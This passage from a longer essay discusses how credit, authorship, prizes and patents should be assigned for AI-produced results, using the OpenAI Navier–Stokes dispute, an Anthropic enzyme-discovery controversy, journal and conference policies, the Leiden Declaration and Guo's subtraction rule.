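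Buckmaster says Bubeck twice "asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship." Bubeck says he never wanted to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and objected only to an Anthropic employee being an author of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster doesn't say in that sentence which paper he means, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem.

| | Agreed | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
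| Timing | OpenAI began after hearing a rumour connected with the pair's work | Whether that work led OpenAI to use a smooth force | What the rumour said, and when the successful group began to use a force |
| User data | The pair used OpenAI's products, and no one has shown that their data helped | Nothing directly, since OpenAI denies any recent influence and Buckmaster says he doesn't know | Whether older sessions were in the training data |
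| Authorship | OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first and to have Buckmaster write up its proof | Whose authorship of which paper Bubeck objected to, and whether a remark about Buckmaster's career was a threat | The exact words of the private calls |

Bubeck has apologised for asking why Buckmaster would ruin his career, and says he withdrew the remark at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said everyone on the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout."

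The offers were generous, but accepting them would have made the record less accurate. Bubeck first promised Buckmaster and Alpöge the accolades for a theorem they had not proved. If Buckmaster had written up the proof, he would have deserved credit for explaining it and been accountable for the explanation, but readers might have thought he had discovered the proof.

### Dividing the credit

The four kinds of credit give each contributor a different share.

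| Contributor | Record of causes | Recognition | Reward | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The published strategy, if the model learned from it | For the strategy | A strong claim | For their own papers |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | The rumour about their work, and perhaps their drafts | For the Euler blowup with a smooth force | A strong claim for Euler | For their own papers |
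| OpenAI's agents | Finding the proof | For the proof, if competence is enough | None, unless they have interests | None |
| People at OpenAI | Building the system and directing the search | For the system and the direction | Reputation, though the company does not intend to claim the prize | The company, as the named author |

If researchers showed that the model had only recombined existing ideas, recognition for those ideas would go to the people who had them, and the record of causes would list more sources. The most likely sources are public. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work on how waves change in a moving fluid, and work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi on using oscillations to produce a desired transfer of momentum. The agents would keep recognition for finding ideas that fit together and making them work, which is a large part of a proof that runs to more than 160 pages.

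The rest of the table would hardly change. Even Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's claim doesn't depend on what the model did, because they published the strategy first.

Whether the model learned from user data is still unknown, and the answer could change the division of credit more. If the model learned a decisive step from Buckmaster's drafts, he and Alpöge would deserve credit for that step in the Navier–Stokes proof as well as for their own theorem. The drafts could not have contained the whole proof, because the pair did not have one.

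### Companies and people as authors

"OpenAI" is the only author named on the company's unit distance paper and on both of its papers about fluids. The European Mathematical Society noted that the Navier–Stokes paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, but the author line names no person and no model. Readers can tell which organisation has to correct a mistake, but not who chose the problem variants, decided to move the agents or wrote the text, so it is hard to credit those people for their work.

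Other mathematicians have started to cite OpenAI as they would a human author. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) start from what they call the "compact forced blowup solution of OpenAI." They take any smooth flow, alter it so that the fluid is still in a small region, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there. The two flows don't affect each other, so the combined flow blows up too. This shows that a blowup exists near every smooth solution.

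Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University took on much the same job that Buckmaster had declined. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrites the part of the proof that constructs the vortex. The new version of that part is at least 179 pages long, longer than OpenAI's whole proof. It fills in calculations, explains how the pieces depend on one another and introduces a new simplified model of the vortex's core. It also cites work by Alpöge and Buckmaster and by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) does the same for the pulses.

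Both papers include the sentence "We claim no original mathematical contribution." This accurately describes who proved the theorem, but it also shows how little credit mathematicians expect for understanding a theorem. By William Thurston's standard, Lei and Ren have done some of the most useful work on the result so far, and a simplified model that makes a proof easier to follow is a contribution to mathematics.

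Reports of Alpöge's work usually name him instead of his employer. Smithsonian Magazine says that he "used one of Anthropic's A.I. models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture", an old problem in algebra. After the Riemann hypothesis result in November, commentators assigned credit differently. Gary Marcus's headline said that Alpöge had solved it with Claude's help. Scott Aaronson's headline joked that the "stochastic parrots" had proved it, and Frank Landymore's called it "the AI Proof."

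These descriptions imply very different amounts of human work. Readers who are told that a person proved a theorem with a model's help will assume that the person supplied the main ideas, but no human has read the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge can answer questions about how he ran the project, but he has to rely on Lean, as everyone else does, to know that the proof is correct. OpenAI's practice, by contrast, gives people too little credit. The company's staff made decisions that affected the outcome, but the author line names none of them.

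People can disagree even about whether to credit a person or a company. Buckmaster described his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration without any official involvement by their employers. Bubeck replied that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. If Bubeck is right about the models, an account of how the proof came about should include Anthropic. That would not mean the company should share the credit for work it neither planned nor directed.

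### A CRISPR-like system in DNA databases

Biologists had a similar dispute the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as saying the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

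Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

If Anthropic is right, the match is a coincidence, which is easier to believe here than it would be for a long proof. Mathematicians writing a long proof have to choose among many possible constructions, whereas the enzyme system already existed in nature, and two teams that search similar DNA data for similar patterns can both find it. This also makes the Copenhagen team's claim hard to test, since one would expect a match whether or not information had leaked.

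If Mestre's explanation is right and Anthropic's staff guided the agents closely, some of the recognition should move from Claude to those people, but the Copenhagen team would gain nothing. If Claude had instead learned of the system through a leak from the team's conversations, the team would deserve recognition for finding it. Under the priority rule, Anthropic has the advantage in either case because it announced the finding first. But as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, so whoever works that out may end up with much of the credit.

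## Rules and proposals for authorship, prizes and patents

Journals, prize committees and patent offices need rules they can apply to every paper or invention they receive, even when nobody knows how a model reached a particular result. Almost all of them exclude models, for reasons that have little to do with whether models reason.

### Why journals do not accept models as authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the authorship rules that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

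- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
- help to write the paper or revise it critically;
- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for the whole work.

The editors exclude chatbots from authorship because a chatbot "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Models already do much of what the first two conditions describe, so the exclusion rests on accountability and would also apply to a model that reasoned perfectly.

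The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires people to cite the sources that an AI tool used without attribution. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals may treat undisclosed use of AI as misconduct.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, argues that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper and, since they aren't legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or sign copyright agreements (COPE, 2023). The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted COPE's statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*). COPE also recommends that journals retract papers that conceal the involvement of AI, which its guidelines list alongside fraud and fictitious authorship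 (Retraction Watch, *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*).

A company can sign a licence and declare its interests, so COPE's legal objection would not exclude it. But ICMJE requires a group that publishes under one name to identify the members who take credit and responsibility. OpenAI's unit distance and Navier–Stokes papers name no individuals in their author lines, so a journal following ICMJE's rules would have had to ask for names.

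Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, used to tell authors that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria". Its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gave accountability as the main reason. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) now prohibits authors from assigning authorship or accountability to an AI system. It also prohibits using a model "to generate core research reasoning without disclosure", which suggests that the editors think models might be able to produce such reasoning.

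Some journals give a reason that depends on what models can do. Revista Prospectiva's *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, the policy of a journal at Universidad del Valle in Colombia, states that AI tools can't initiate original research without human direction. The publisher Wiley has used much the same wording. This claim is about initiative rather than reasoning, and it still fits the famous results of 2026, because people chose those problems. It would become false if someone built an agent that read the literature and picked its own questions. Revista Prospectiva would still exclude that agent from authorship, because its policy also cites accountability.

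arXiv, the site where mathematicians and physicists post papers before journals review them, doesn't allow AI authors either. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, and authors must report any significant use of AI. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that such errors are the authors' responsibility. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Moderators can easily prove that a reference is invented. It is much harder to prove that a model used a real paper that nobody cited, which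 is what Steven Miller alleged about OpenAI's sphere-packing result.

All these policies identify who is responsible for a paper, but they can leave it with no eligible author. Suppose one person types a single prompt, a model proves a theorem, and a second person checks the proof and offers to take responsibility for it. ICMJE requires every author to contribute substantially and to be accountable for the work. The model contributed most but can't be accountable, and the person who checked the proof contributed little to the discovery. ICMJE recommends acknowledging anyone who doesn't meet both requirements, so the paper would have no authors.

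*Quick clarification on authorship* suggests giving credit for a publication's good points to whoever will take the blame for its bad ones. That would determine whom to list as an author, but it would also reward people for ideas they did not have. *Research after AI* observes that a person can be responsible for the final paper and still be unsure whether its central insight was theirs.

### The Leiden Declaration

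Sixteen researchers began drafting a statement after a conference in Leiden in September 2025 (Harris, 2026, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Journal policies mostly cover who may sign a paper, but the declaration also covers credit. It reserves credit and responsibility for "humans within the mathematical community", on the grounds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

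This argument applies whether or not models can reason. Even if OpenAI's model reasoned brilliantly about unit distances, it still needed the towers of fields that Golod and Shafarevich discovered. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one the declaration draws. The labour behind a result is a good reason to credit the people who did it, but not to deny credit to whoever, or whatever, put their work together. Mathematicians don't deny one another credit on those grounds.

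The declaration also asks authors to make a "proactive effort" to find and credit the sources that made a result possible, because automated tools are known to be bad at attribution. If they cannot attribute a result satisfactorily, they should state this in the paper. This rule does depend on how models work, because a model that recorded where each idea came from would remove much of the need for it. The searchable training data that Elchanan Mossel wants would make the rule easier to follow. Without it, an author may search for a lemma's source, find nothing, and have to say so in the paper. Readers would then know not to credit her with the lemma, though the earlier author would still get no credit.

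In *AI and Mathematics*, Juhász (2026) compares a model that has a conversation in its training data to a mathematician who hears an idea in conversation, forgets the conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He thinks mathematicians should separate proper attribution and confidentiality from complaints about competition, which he considers more common in mathematics than the reaction to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work suggested.

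Bachman (2026), in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that even perfect citation would not preserve credit for long. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the earlier results those depend on. If a model's proof uses a theorem that another model proved with a person's lemma, the newest paper will cite only the theorem. As AI proofs multiply, fewer citations will go directly to people's work, even if everyone follows the rules. Bachman thinks mathematicians may have to accept this loss in return for faster progress, and he would rather see them invent new forms of recognition than defend the old ones.

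The sharpest disagreement is over whether to reserve authorship for people. Harris (2026) reports in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales both objected to the passage that does so. Hales led a computer-checked proof about stacking spheres. Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, chooses problems and proves its solutions in a form a computer can check, which would leave a person nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Both men consider an AI system the legitimate author of the unit distance disproof. OpenAI also holds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

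Harris, who helped write the declaration, replies that reasoning alone can't settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention. Particle physicists have had to invent such conventions. In 1988 a collaboration at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on its physics papers, but its engineers only on the first. In 1994 a group at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. Harris thinks an author must intend to be one, so he would not call a pile of blocks an author if it fell and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also notes that nobody proposed blaming the tank for the gas leak at Bhopal.

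He is right that the physicists' rules were choices. But a convention can still misrepresent what happened, and OpenAI objects that a human name on a machine's proof would do so. The blocks are a weak comparison because they would produce the proof by luck. Intention is a better reason to exclude models, but readers would still need to know who found the proof. The author line can follow the declaration, and the text can state plainly that a model supplied the argument.

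### A conference with AI authors

In October 2025 James Zou of Stanford and his colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference that required each paper to list an AI system as its first author and allowed people as co-authors. AI models wrote the first reviews, and human experts then assessed the most promising papers. The organisers argued that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to play down what their models did, which makes it hard to learn how good the models are.

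The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped with the reviewing, said the papers she read were technically correct but neither interesting nor important. Her judgement covers only a few papers by 2025 models, and later models have proved important theorems. The authorship rule made the author line a record of who had done most of the work, regardless of the work's quality.

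The experiment shows that a publisher can name a model as an author and still hold people accountable, as long as people sign too. But only the human co-authors could list the paper on a CV, so they received the practical reward.

### Disclosure by function

Most journals record a model's contribution in a disclosure statement. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and he opens the essay with his own. He used a model to find examples, look for legal precedents, supply words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself. Readers learn much more from this than from a sentence saying only that he used AI.

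Qi Guo also wants authors to disclose AI use by function, with categories such as literature search, counterexample search, proof repair and drafting. Guo would usually leave out the product's name so that papers don't become advertisements. When other researchers need exact details of the system to repeat the work, Guo would keep those in a separate record.

In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that saying which model proved Lemmas 1, 2 and 3 distributes credit but doesn't describe a method. Mathematicians rarely needed methods sections when everyone worked by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. Now that methods differ, Huiberts wants a full methods section, which could easily fill a page, because researchers have to understand their instruments, as astronomers have to understand telescopes. On this argument, the exact model matters, along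 with how the author used it.

Knowing what a model did is more useful for deciding credit than knowing the product's name. An author has a much stronger claim to a lemma if the model only checked its algebra than if the model suggested it. A label such as "proposed Lemma 2" is also accurate whether the model retrieved the lemma or reasoned its way to it.

### Prizes, conferences and hiring

The Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require that a solution be published in what the institute calls a Qualifying Outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution before the institute considers it. The institute does not accept solutions directly. If a qualifying journal published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029.

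The institute's summary of these conditions doesn't mention AI, and none of them depends on how the solver worked. The Riemann proof will test what general acceptance means, because proof checkers have verified it but mathematicians may want a version they can read before they accept it. The two-year wait leaves time to write one.

Under the institute's original rules, its advisers also had to consider whether a solution depended crucially on earlier published insights, and they could recommend sharing the prize. This provision matters for Navier–Stokes, where Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa published the strategy first and OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. No prize has been shared on these grounds, but Grigori Perelman made a similar complaint about credit when he turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed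 as much as he had.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that this is because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may use AI, but they may submit no more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

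This rule assumes that models are good at producing results, so evidence that they reason would only strengthen the case for it. It rewards an author for understanding, wherever the proof came from. But a video is a weak test, because a model can write the script and the viewer can't interrupt with a question. A live interview would be harder to fake. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty have urged hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own papers, and to consider at most three of a candidate's works since July 2026, in addition to any earlier ones.

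Limits like these do more to protect readers' time than to settle who gets credit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators. Since October, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month, a rule it calls a stopgap. FOCS, the other main conference in the field, is still asking theorists how it should change, in a survey announced above a guest post by the computer scientist Mark Braverman. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it treats mathematicians as spectators. These rules support his objection, since each one is a decision about what to reward.

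### Patents and the test of conception

People can patent drugs, machines and industrial methods, but not theorems, and a patent application must name an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this requirement by applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor of both. He claimed the patents on the grounds that he owned DABUS.

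In the United States, the federal appeals court for patents rejected Thaler's patent applications in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that Congress meant a human being, as the word ordinarily does. The court said it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" about the nature of invention. In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

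The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser", and the court held that this must be a person. Thaler argued that he owned whatever his machine, DABUS, produced, as a farmer owns a cow's calf. The court replied that this principle applies to physical property, not to ideas for inventions. It added that the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

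Each court interpreted a statute and did not decide whether DABUS had invented anything. The rulings would therefore have been the same for a machine with excellent reasoning, unless lawmakers had changed the statute first.

In American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea is complete when someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and government scientists then tested it against the virus in human cells. In 1994 an appeals court held that the company's scientists had conceived the treatment before those tests, although they could not yet know that it would work.

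Suppose a chemist wants to block an enzyme. If she thinks of a molecule and a model predicts that it will work, she has conceived the invention, and the model's role resembles that of the government laboratory. If she states only the goal and the model supplies the molecule, she has no definite idea of it until she reads the answer. It is less clear whether reading and understanding the answer counts as conception.

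In February 2024 the US Patent Office issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions. It required a person to contribute significantly to each claimed invention, using a test that courts had developed for disputes between human co-inventors. Giving a model a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It reasoned that a model cannot be a co-inventor because it is not a person, so the test for joint invention does not apply to a person's use of a model. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention.

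The comparison with equipment fits when the chemist thought of the molecule herself, but not well when the model proposed it, because microscopes don't propose molecules. If no person conceived the molecule, the invention has no inventor, just as the theorem from a single prompt had no author. An applicant therefore has a reason to exaggerate the human contribution.

Whether a model retrieved, recombined or reasoned matters more when patent examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. If an old paper already describes the molecule and its use, the invention is not new and nobody can patent it. If the invention joins known parts, examiners ask whether a person with ordinary skill would have found the combination obvious. They therefore judge a recombination by comparing it with what was already known, and never have to look inside the model. Under the statute, "patentability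 shall not be negated by the manner in which the invention was made".

### Guo's rule applied to one paper

Guo's proposal for judging papers is a little like patent law's obviousness test, with AI tools in place of the person of ordinary skill. An evaluator subtracts every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and credits the author only for what is left. Guo thinks nobody can reliably detect hidden use of AI from a paper's style, so the same baseline applies to everyone. The proposal has an advantage over disclosure rules, because an author gains nothing by concealing a model's help.

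Suppose a mathematician who studies networks with coloured links asks a new question about them. She defines a quantity she calls tension, uses it to prove a lemma, derives her main theorem and works out some small examples, all without AI. Under the rule, a hiring committee divides 100 points among the parts of her paper, then subtracts the points for whatever the available tools could have done.

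| Part of the paper | Full points | If tools can only calculate | If tools can also prove stated results | If tools can also invent useful definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Definition of tension | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Lemma | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Main theorem | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Examples | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit to the author | 100 | 90 | 40 | 15 |

Her credit falls from 90 points to 40 and then to 15, although the paper stays the same. Current tools can prove many results that people state for them, so a committee in late 2026 might well give her about 40. The committee would not need to know whether the tools reason, because she would lose the same 20 points if a model could produce the lemma by retrieving two old papers and combining them.

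The committee would have to settle several details before it could use the rule, including which date to use. Patent examiners judge obviousness as of a fixed date, usually the day the inventor filed the application, so later progress can't make an old invention obvious. Guo's rule needs a similar date, or her credit will keep shrinking as the tools improve after she publishes. The tools must also not have had access to her paper, since a model that had could repeat the lemma.

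The committee must also set a budget for how many attempts the tool gets. A tool with a 2% chance of proving the lemma on each independent attempt will probably fail on a single try, but it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The committee must then decide what information to give the tool. It might prove the lemma at once if given the definition of tension, but might never look for the lemma without that definition.

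Juhász starts from a result's value to the public. He compares mathematics with medicine, where nobody would refuse a cure for cancer because a machine had found it, and he wants to enlarge mathematical knowledge whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. This is compatible with much of Guo's rule, since a theorem can be valuable even if its author deserves little credit. They differ over work that a person does unaided but a machine could have done. Guo would subtract all of it from the person's credit, while Juhász thinks people can still value it as a human achievement, as they value handmade goods.

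Hiring committees have some reason to prefer Guo's rule, because they need to know what a candidate can add to the tools they already have. The rule is hard on people early in their careers. A doctoral student starting a four-year project has to guess which parts a machine will be able to do by the time she finishes.
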